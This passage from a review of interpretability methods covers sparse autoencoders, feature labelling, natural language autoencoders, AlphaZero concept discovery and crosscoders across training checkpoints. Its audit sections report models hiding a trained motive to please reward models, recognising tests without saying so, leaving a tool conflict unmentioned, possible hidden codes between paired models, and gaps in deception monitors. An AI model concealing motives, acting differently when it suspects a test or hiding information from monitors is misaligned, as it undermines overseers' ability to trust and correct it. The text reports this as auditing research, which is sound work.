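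| Method | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The features of the trained network together nearly determine the Othello board, and comparison with the random network shows that this depends on what the network has learned. But a fact about a single square usually has no feature of its own. Many features detect something narrower, such as a common arrangement of several pieces. When such a feature is active, the fact is reliably true, but the feature is often inactive even when the fact is true. The dictionary therefore contains most of the information about the board but divides it differently from the probe. The interventions on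 Othello-GPT showed that the probe's directions affect the moves.

Some features would have been hard to list beforehand, such as a chess feature that responds when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. The benchmark counts such a feature only if a researcher thought to include it. But it also shows differences that the usual measures miss. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by sparsity and reconstruction error, but the larger ones scored better on the benchmark.

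### Whether the same features return

If a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, training a second one on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

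The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the experimenters used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and only 30% did on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

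Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to definite articles and other words typical of formal and legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in an automatic test. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Older autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty shared more features with one another than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of small dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

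Two dictionaries of the same unchanged Pythia network differ in more than half of their features, so a difference between dictionaries from two checkpoints is no evidence that a concept has changed. Crosscoders use one dictionary for all the checkpoints, so there are no separate dictionaries to match.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply to Paulo and Belrose. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, how often a similar direction reappears. The average was about 75%, and most features reappeared almost always or almost never. Removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing even four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are also active less often, and more of them respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

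Gerasimov and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two autoencoders can cover the same plane with different pairs. The unstable features of different autoencoders seem to occupy much the same region of activation space. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The argument also supports only the stability of regions, not of individual features, and a goal has to refer to something more definite than a region. A concept with little effect on average prediction can still be important, since a goal may depend on something that rarely comes up.

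As a practical remedy based on the same experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

More data helps too, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has had enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. At 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that two dictionaries converge on the same features as data grows, but only under certain conditions. One condition, which more data cannot bring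 about, is that all the best solutions contain the same features.

### Whether features are complete and indivisible

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice. If it improves, the feature adds something new. When they compared a dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536, they classed 657 of the larger dictionary's features as new, so the smaller one lacked some information and didn't just represent it more coarsely. One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the smaller dictionary resembles it.

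To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four units from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination that included science, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore meaningful, but the decompositions are far from complete, since they account for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts also closely resemble features that smaller dictionaries find directly. Even with incomplete decompositions, it is hard to argue that "Einstein" is an indivisible unit of GPT-2's ontology.

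### Absorption

A feature can also seem to match a familiar concept but fail to respond to some examples of it, for no obvious reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not respond to "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" responds instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. Because the "short" feature is about five times as active as the first feature, it supplies roughly the usual amount of the concept. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the "starts with S" component was first removed from its direction.

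The cause is the same sparsity penalty that favours "blue square". Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one feature that combines the two is penalised less than two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment, giving an autoencoder four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the data were changed so that one feature occurred only together with another, the unit for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present, and the unit for the specific feature absorbed the general feature's direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, and changing the dictionaries' size or sparsity did not remove it.

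Absorption makes a concept's boundary appear in the wrong place. A researcher relying on the dictionary would conclude that the model doesn't count "short" as a word that starts with S, when the sparsity penalty caused the omission. A feature for deception could have similar gaps, and someone using it as a monitor would have no warning of them.

### Comparison with plain probes

If features were the network's own concepts, probes built from them should work well, especially when labelled examples are few. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they fitted a probe to the autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether these probes would help a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does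 best on validation data. Adding the probes to five ordinary methods slightly reduced average test performance. The researcher would have picked them for 14 tasks, and on average that choice did not improve test performance.

Autoencoders did no better than ordinary methods when examples were few, classes were unequal or labels were wrong, although these harder conditions might have given them an advantage. Their features often generalised worse to altered inputs. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did little better than chance in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

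Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how the probes were compared. Autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens.

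Defenders can reply that such tests use concepts someone has already named, whereas a dictionary is meant to suggest concepts nobody has named. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only slightly. They also give an example of discovery, in which one feature kept contradicting the labels in a standard collection of sentences marked grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models, voting by majority, judged a quarter of the labels wrong. An ordinary probe raised the same suspicion, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This modest advantage supports using features as a source of hypotheses more than as a complete list of the model's concepts.

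*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) further weakens the older evidence. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values. On probes that use five features, the random versions come within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions. The board-game control does not contradict this, because it randomised the network but still trained the autoencoder. The claim that a dictionary is *the* list of a model's concepts now has little support. The case for dictionaries depends on the features that keep reappearing and on which further tests those features pass.

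### Extracting relations

A dictionary is a flat list, and absorption shows that it poorly represents the relation between a kind and its subkinds, one of the most common relations between concepts. Other methods are designed to find this relation directly. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extract class hierarchies from models such as CLIP, which map images and texts into a single space so that a picture lies close to its description.

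The procedure starts with a list of specific classes, such as cat, frog and truck, and averages the vectors of many examples of each. It then joins the two closest classes under a new parent, places the parent at their average, and repeats until a single tree remains. It names the parents by matching them to the closest entries in WordNet, a large database of English words, using each entry only once. The researcher has to supply the starting classes, but the groups above them come from the model.

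These groups can reveal that a model classifies things on an unwanted basis. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, which introduced an earlier version of the method, illustrates this with frog, cat, dog and horse. A model could separate the frog from the three mammals, or it could group the animals by the usual background of their photographs. With either grouping, the model might classify ordinary pictures accurately.

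Clustering produces a tree whether or not the model has a hierarchy, so Schwalbe and colleagues tested how well the trees describe the models' classifications. They classified each image by starting at the top of the tree and moving repeatedly to the closest child, then divided the accuracy of this method by the accuracy of choosing the closest class directly. Across 13 models, this ratio averaged 94% for ten classes, 55% for a hundred, and 26% for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A large tree is a poor summary of how these models classify, though it may still show fairly well which classes they treat as similar.

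They also compared the trees with three human-written ontologies. Trees built from text vectors agreed with these slightly better than trees built from image vectors, but the image vectors classified much more accurately (74% against 52%). Across models, those that classified more accurately tended to agree less with the human-written ontologies. The same model may therefore contain two different hierarchies for the same classes.

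### Judging an extracted dictionary

Published scores are an uncertain guide to a dictionary's quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Scores on two of its measures, meant to test whether switching off features has a selective effect, can get worse the longer an autoencoder trains. In a comparison of four close variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Among measures of anything other than reconstruction, the most reliable was a version of the 113-task probing comparison.

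The following checks address the failures described above:

- Train several dictionaries from different seeds and record how often each feature reappears. Repeat with another dictionary size to see which features split or combine.
- Run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and on an autoencoder with random directions. Only the margin over both controls counts in favour of the dictionary.
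- Fit an ordinary probe for the concept that a feature seems to represent, and inspect the cases that the probe catches and the feature misses. Include translations and unusual wordings.
- Switch the feature off and measure the change in the model's output. If nothing changes, look for the same information in other features before concluding that the model does not use it.
- Repeat each benchmark on the same dictionary to measure its noise. For one common setting in SAEBench, Chanin found that two single runs must differ by 0.083 to indicate a real difference, when the average score was only 0.094.

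## Putting the extracted concepts into human terms

The features a sparse autoencoder finds have no names. To work out what a feature represents, a researcher usually starts with the texts that activate it most strongly. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but an autoencoder may have tens of thousands, so researchers have language models write the labels.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

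The usual procedure uses two models. An explainer reads excerpts in which the feature is active and describes what they have in common. A scorer then uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on other excerpts. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens of text and picked 64 features at random from each autoencoder. For each feature, the explainer received 20 excerpts of 32 tokens, ten that activated it and ten chosen at random.

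*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common ways to score a feature's label. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token. In detection, it only decides whether the feature is active somewhere in an excerpt, which takes less compute. In fuzzing, it judges individual tokens within an excerpt, which better reveals a label that fits the topic but picks out the wrong words. For detection and fuzzing, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

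Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. If a feature responds strongly to poodles and weakly to all other dogs, its strongest examples are all about poodles, and the explainer will probably label it "poodles". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing examples from the whole range of strengths gave significantly better scores than using only the strongest. Adding more examples soon stopped helping.

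Labels can also be too broad, and the standard test easily misses this. Suppose a feature responds only to poodles and the explainer labels it "dogs". That label fits every activating excerpt. If one random excerpt in a thousand mentions a dog, a sample of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, so the wrong label nearly always gets a perfect detection score. Only excerpts about other dogs would expose the error. Likewise, the "living room" label for the feature that failed on French text would pass if all the excerpts were in English.

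A scorer may succeed without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the test data that make this possible. One of its controls is a scorer trained with the explanation left blank, so that scorer's performance cannot come from the explanation. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to choices made in setting up the procedure.

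An easy precaution is to repeat the labelling. *DECODE* (2026) uses three independent explanations for each of 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, scores each explanation in three ways, and measures how far the explanations agree. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a label, but agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right, because similar models may make the same mistake.

### Natural language autoencoders

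In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes a whole activation in ordinary prose, without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build it from two copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the experimenters replace its list of numbers with the activation *h*, suitably scaled. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads the description, without access to *h*, and a final linear step turns its own last activation into an estimate *ĥ*. Training tries to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The measure of success is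 the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Without training on activations, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

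The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained together, which needs no lists. The verbalizer describes an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose to 0.6–0.8.

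This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments without the preparatory stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. To look for a hidden code in the finished system, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes content.

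The team also tested whether descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Results on five such tests improved during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions became more informative, but the descriptions may not be needed for these tasks, because a model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

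#### Invented detail

Many specific statements in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, it quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although one might have expected better reconstruction to reduce it.

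Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. Their error analysis covers only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can check the more interesting claims, about the model's internal reasoning, in the same way.

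Interventions offer an indirect check on the descriptions. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme with "rabbit". The experimenters rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

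The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, a prompt asked for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did, even though the edited words did not include an answer. The behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt and did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

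#### Findings from audits

The most convincing audit result is one that the team could confirm in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. The pattern suggested that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and the team later found such examples.

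In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an analysis of which features contributed to the output supported this.

The descriptions also suggest that models often represent a situation as a test without saying so. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's response in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. It happened for 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of conversations in ordinary use.

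There is no direct record of what the model represented, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they pushed activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts tended to lower it. These results are good reasons to use the measure for comparisons, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a blackmail scenario, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

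A harder test was an auditing game, in which one model tried to find the hidden motive of another, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The target's training documents described 52 things that reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, wrongly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. Its hidden motive was to satisfy whatever mistaken preferences of reward models it had learned about. Anthropic reports that an auditor without access to the training data found this motive in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and under 3% with other tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive that connected them.

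The comparison suggests that free text is better for finding a broad concept. However, the descriptions named the motive only when the activations came from just before the middle of the network, a layer the team chose because earlier work had located the concept there. When the activations came from two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive. Also, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained the story about reward models. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it makes it harder to tell whether the concept was in the activation or came from the verbalizer.

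The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation then requires about 500 tokens of description, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Each output is a paragraph about one activation rather than a list of categories, so someone still has to work out which phrases in thousands of paragraphs refer to the same concept.

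### Concepts without a human word

A verbalizer has to describe everything in existing language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", though they call the concern speculative. Researchers can study this possibility in chess, because computers play better than any human and people have recorded their ideas about the game for centuries.

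AlphaZero is a network that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts still correspond to its internal representations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that humans lack.

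AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut's team compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, on the assumption that a concept may explain the preference. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation at the same point of a rejected one. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

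The term ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, is a sparsity penalty. A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version also has to exclude it. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

Schut and colleagues took positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network with slightly different strengths disagreed about the best move. Most of the vectors they got from these positions were useless or familiar, and they used two filters to remove those.

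The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions in which its vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of the positions and was then tested on others it had not seen. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

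The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers approximated each vector as a combination of *k* basic directions, once using directions from activations on AlphaZero's games and once using directions from activations on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving under 2% of the original set. The positions in human games represent the surviving concepts poorly, but humans may still know them.

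Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new ones. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

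| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4 on a concept that seems to involve quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the black king, retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately, and later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces. In another, a modest queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also say that any verbal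 description will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 if eight concepts improved, two declined and the total gain was 11 puzzles. The gain is still more than twice 0.32, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when only four people took part. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or decline.

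The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a more serious weakness than the arithmetic, especially since the student network had a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters may have learned to expect counterintuitive moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could improve by getting used to its style. The study makes it plausible that people can learn from a machine's examples without having words for the lesson, but it is much weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

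### Giving a concept a new word

A concept without a name is hard to discuss and harder to use in an instruction. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a word to the model's vocabulary. The list of numbers that represents the new word starts as a copy of the list for a neutral word such as "accurate". Training adjusts only the new word's list. Each training example contains a question, a request for an answer of the new kind, one response that shows the concept, and one that does not.

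In the main experiment, the model was Gemma-3-4B-IT and the seven concepts included flattery, refusal, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. The measure of success was how far the word moved the model from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples:

(score with the new word − normal score) / (training score − normal score).

The average was 92%. Six of the concepts scored at least 95%, and long answers only 36%.

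The model could also describe some of its new words. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it mentioned a lack of complete or meaningful answers, although its training contained no such description. Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from answers to a questionnaire, had 83% of the full effect on average, compared with 25% for the first single-word synonym.

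One suggested synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. The term may be too strong here, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. The test is valuable for labels of every kind because it measures a description's effect on the model, not whether it sounds right to a reader.

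Most of these concepts already had English names. One that came closer to being unnamed was the set of responses that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference response. These responses have no obvious shared style or content. Prompts with the new word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The researchers still had to define the concept through examples. A neologism thus lets people refer to a concept that someone can already demonstrate, perhaps including one like Schut's chess plans. It does not find the concept, and the model and its users may still apply the word to different cases.

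### Comparing the model's categories with a human hierarchy

Each of these methods translates one concept, or one activation, at a time. A model could have concepts that closely match "shark" and "whale" and still relate the two differently than a biologist does. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) measure such differences by checking whether a model's confusions fit a hierarchy that people already use. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar.

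The method takes the probability that the model gives to each specific class and adds the probabilities up through the hierarchy, so the value for "flower" is the sum of the values for rose, tulip and the other flowers. Uncertainty at each level is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

which is zero when one category has all the probability. The abstraction match is the average fall in entropy on moving up a level.

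Suppose an image classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of 0.95. If all three are kinds of tree, the next level of the hierarchy assigns all the probability to "tree", so the entropy falls to zero and the match is the full 0.95. If they belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy does not fall. If the classes are shark (0.6), whale (0.2) and dolphin (0.2), the entropy falls only to 0.67, because the hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. All three look much alike in a small photograph, and the low match reflects that the model groups them by appearance while the hierarchy groups them by biology.

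Boggust and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images sorted into 100 classes and 20 broader groups of those classes. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, merging the classes into the group "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. But the model was confident in a single class or group in only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability across at least four separate concepts.

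A poor match may also come from a flaw in the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes in every group, which splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups, and the classifier confused vehicles in one group with vehicles in the other. In another case study, medical experts used the method to compare the labels in a set of hospital records with the official classification of diseases. They found heavy use of "unspecified" codes, a weakness that the next version of the classification had partly addressed.

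Adding up probabilities can also show that a wrong answer is close to a right one. When a language model was asked for the profession of a musician whose correct label was "composer", it gave higher probability to answers such as "magician" and "photographer", but all of its probability was on kinds of artist. A related measure, concept co-confusion, identifies pairs of concepts that a model mixes up even though they are far apart in the hierarchy. One such pair was "lawyer" and "painter", which the experts suspected occurred together in the training data.

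The method uses only the model's outputs, so it has little to measure when a model is confident and correct, and it cannot show how the network stores a category. It also requires a suitable human hierarchy. The case studies involved seven experts and did not compare the method with others. Schwalbe and colleagues' trees are built from the model's own vectors, so they can show how the network stores categories, but they need names afterwards. If both approaches disagree with the human classification in the same place, as they might over sharks and whales, a familiar label is a poor guide to what the model's category includes.

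## Following concepts through pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model's categories form during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They may change again during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, so that others can study these changes.

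The simplest way to follow concepts through training is to train a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match the features by direction. But Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained separately on the same network learn widely different features, and a concept's direction may also change as the network learns.

Another method is to apply one dictionary to every checkpoint. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a dictionary of 512 features on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using exam questions, and then applied it to earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps of training, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps.

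The concepts may have been present at early checkpoints despite the low figures, because a dictionary fitted to the final directions may miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint stored along a different one. When Sawmya and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they rotated the activations to align with those of the largest model, but they applied the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints without this step. The dip and the jump could therefore reflect changes in the concepts or only changes in where the model stored them.

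### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared by several models, layers or checkpoints. Let *x*(*c*) be the activation at checkpoint *c* for some token. The encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths:

*f* = ReLU(Σ *E*(*c*)*x*(*c*) + *b*),

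where the sum runs over the checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation:

*x̂*(*c*) = *f*₁*d*₁(*c*) + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ(*c*) + *g*(*c*).

Here *b* and *g*(*c*) are offsets. Training minimises the total over checkpoints of

‖*x*(*c*) − *x̂*(*c*)‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁(*c*)‖ + … + *f*ₘ‖*d*ₘ(*c*)‖).

A feature thus has one strength for each token but a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations of some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero length. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm summarises this:

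‖*d*ᵢ(2)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(1)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(2)‖).

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and a value near 0.5 means they share it. For example, lengths of 0.2 in the first checkpoint and 0.6 in the second give 0.75.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure of the feature's presence. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to detect when the feature was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

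Because the strengths are shared, a crosscoder cannot give a feature one set of cases early in training and another set later. If a concept comes to cover new cases, the crosscoder has to average the two sets or use separate features. Ge and colleagues did find a few groups of very active features with similar meanings and directions but slightly different patterns of activity. Crosscoders are therefore better at showing that a concept has appeared, faded or moved to a new direction than at showing that the cases it covers have changed.

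The length of a direction also doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. For that purpose, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure a feature's effect on tests that have one right and one wrong continuation. Let

*m* = ln *p*(wrong) − ln *p*(right).

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the increase in *m* when the experimenter sets the feature's strength to zero. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.2, so *m* = −1.10. If removing a feature brings both to 0.4, *m* rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive effect means that the feature supported the right answer. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

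|IE(*c*)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + …).

Bayazit and colleagues estimate each feature's effect from gradients instead of removing the features one at a time. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a share of 0.5 at each, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. The shares also don't show how large the effects are.

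### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit and colleagues applied these measures to Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. Training crosscoders on many checkpoints takes a lot of compute, so they chose a few where accuracy on subject–verb agreement jumped or the activations in the middle layer changed markedly.

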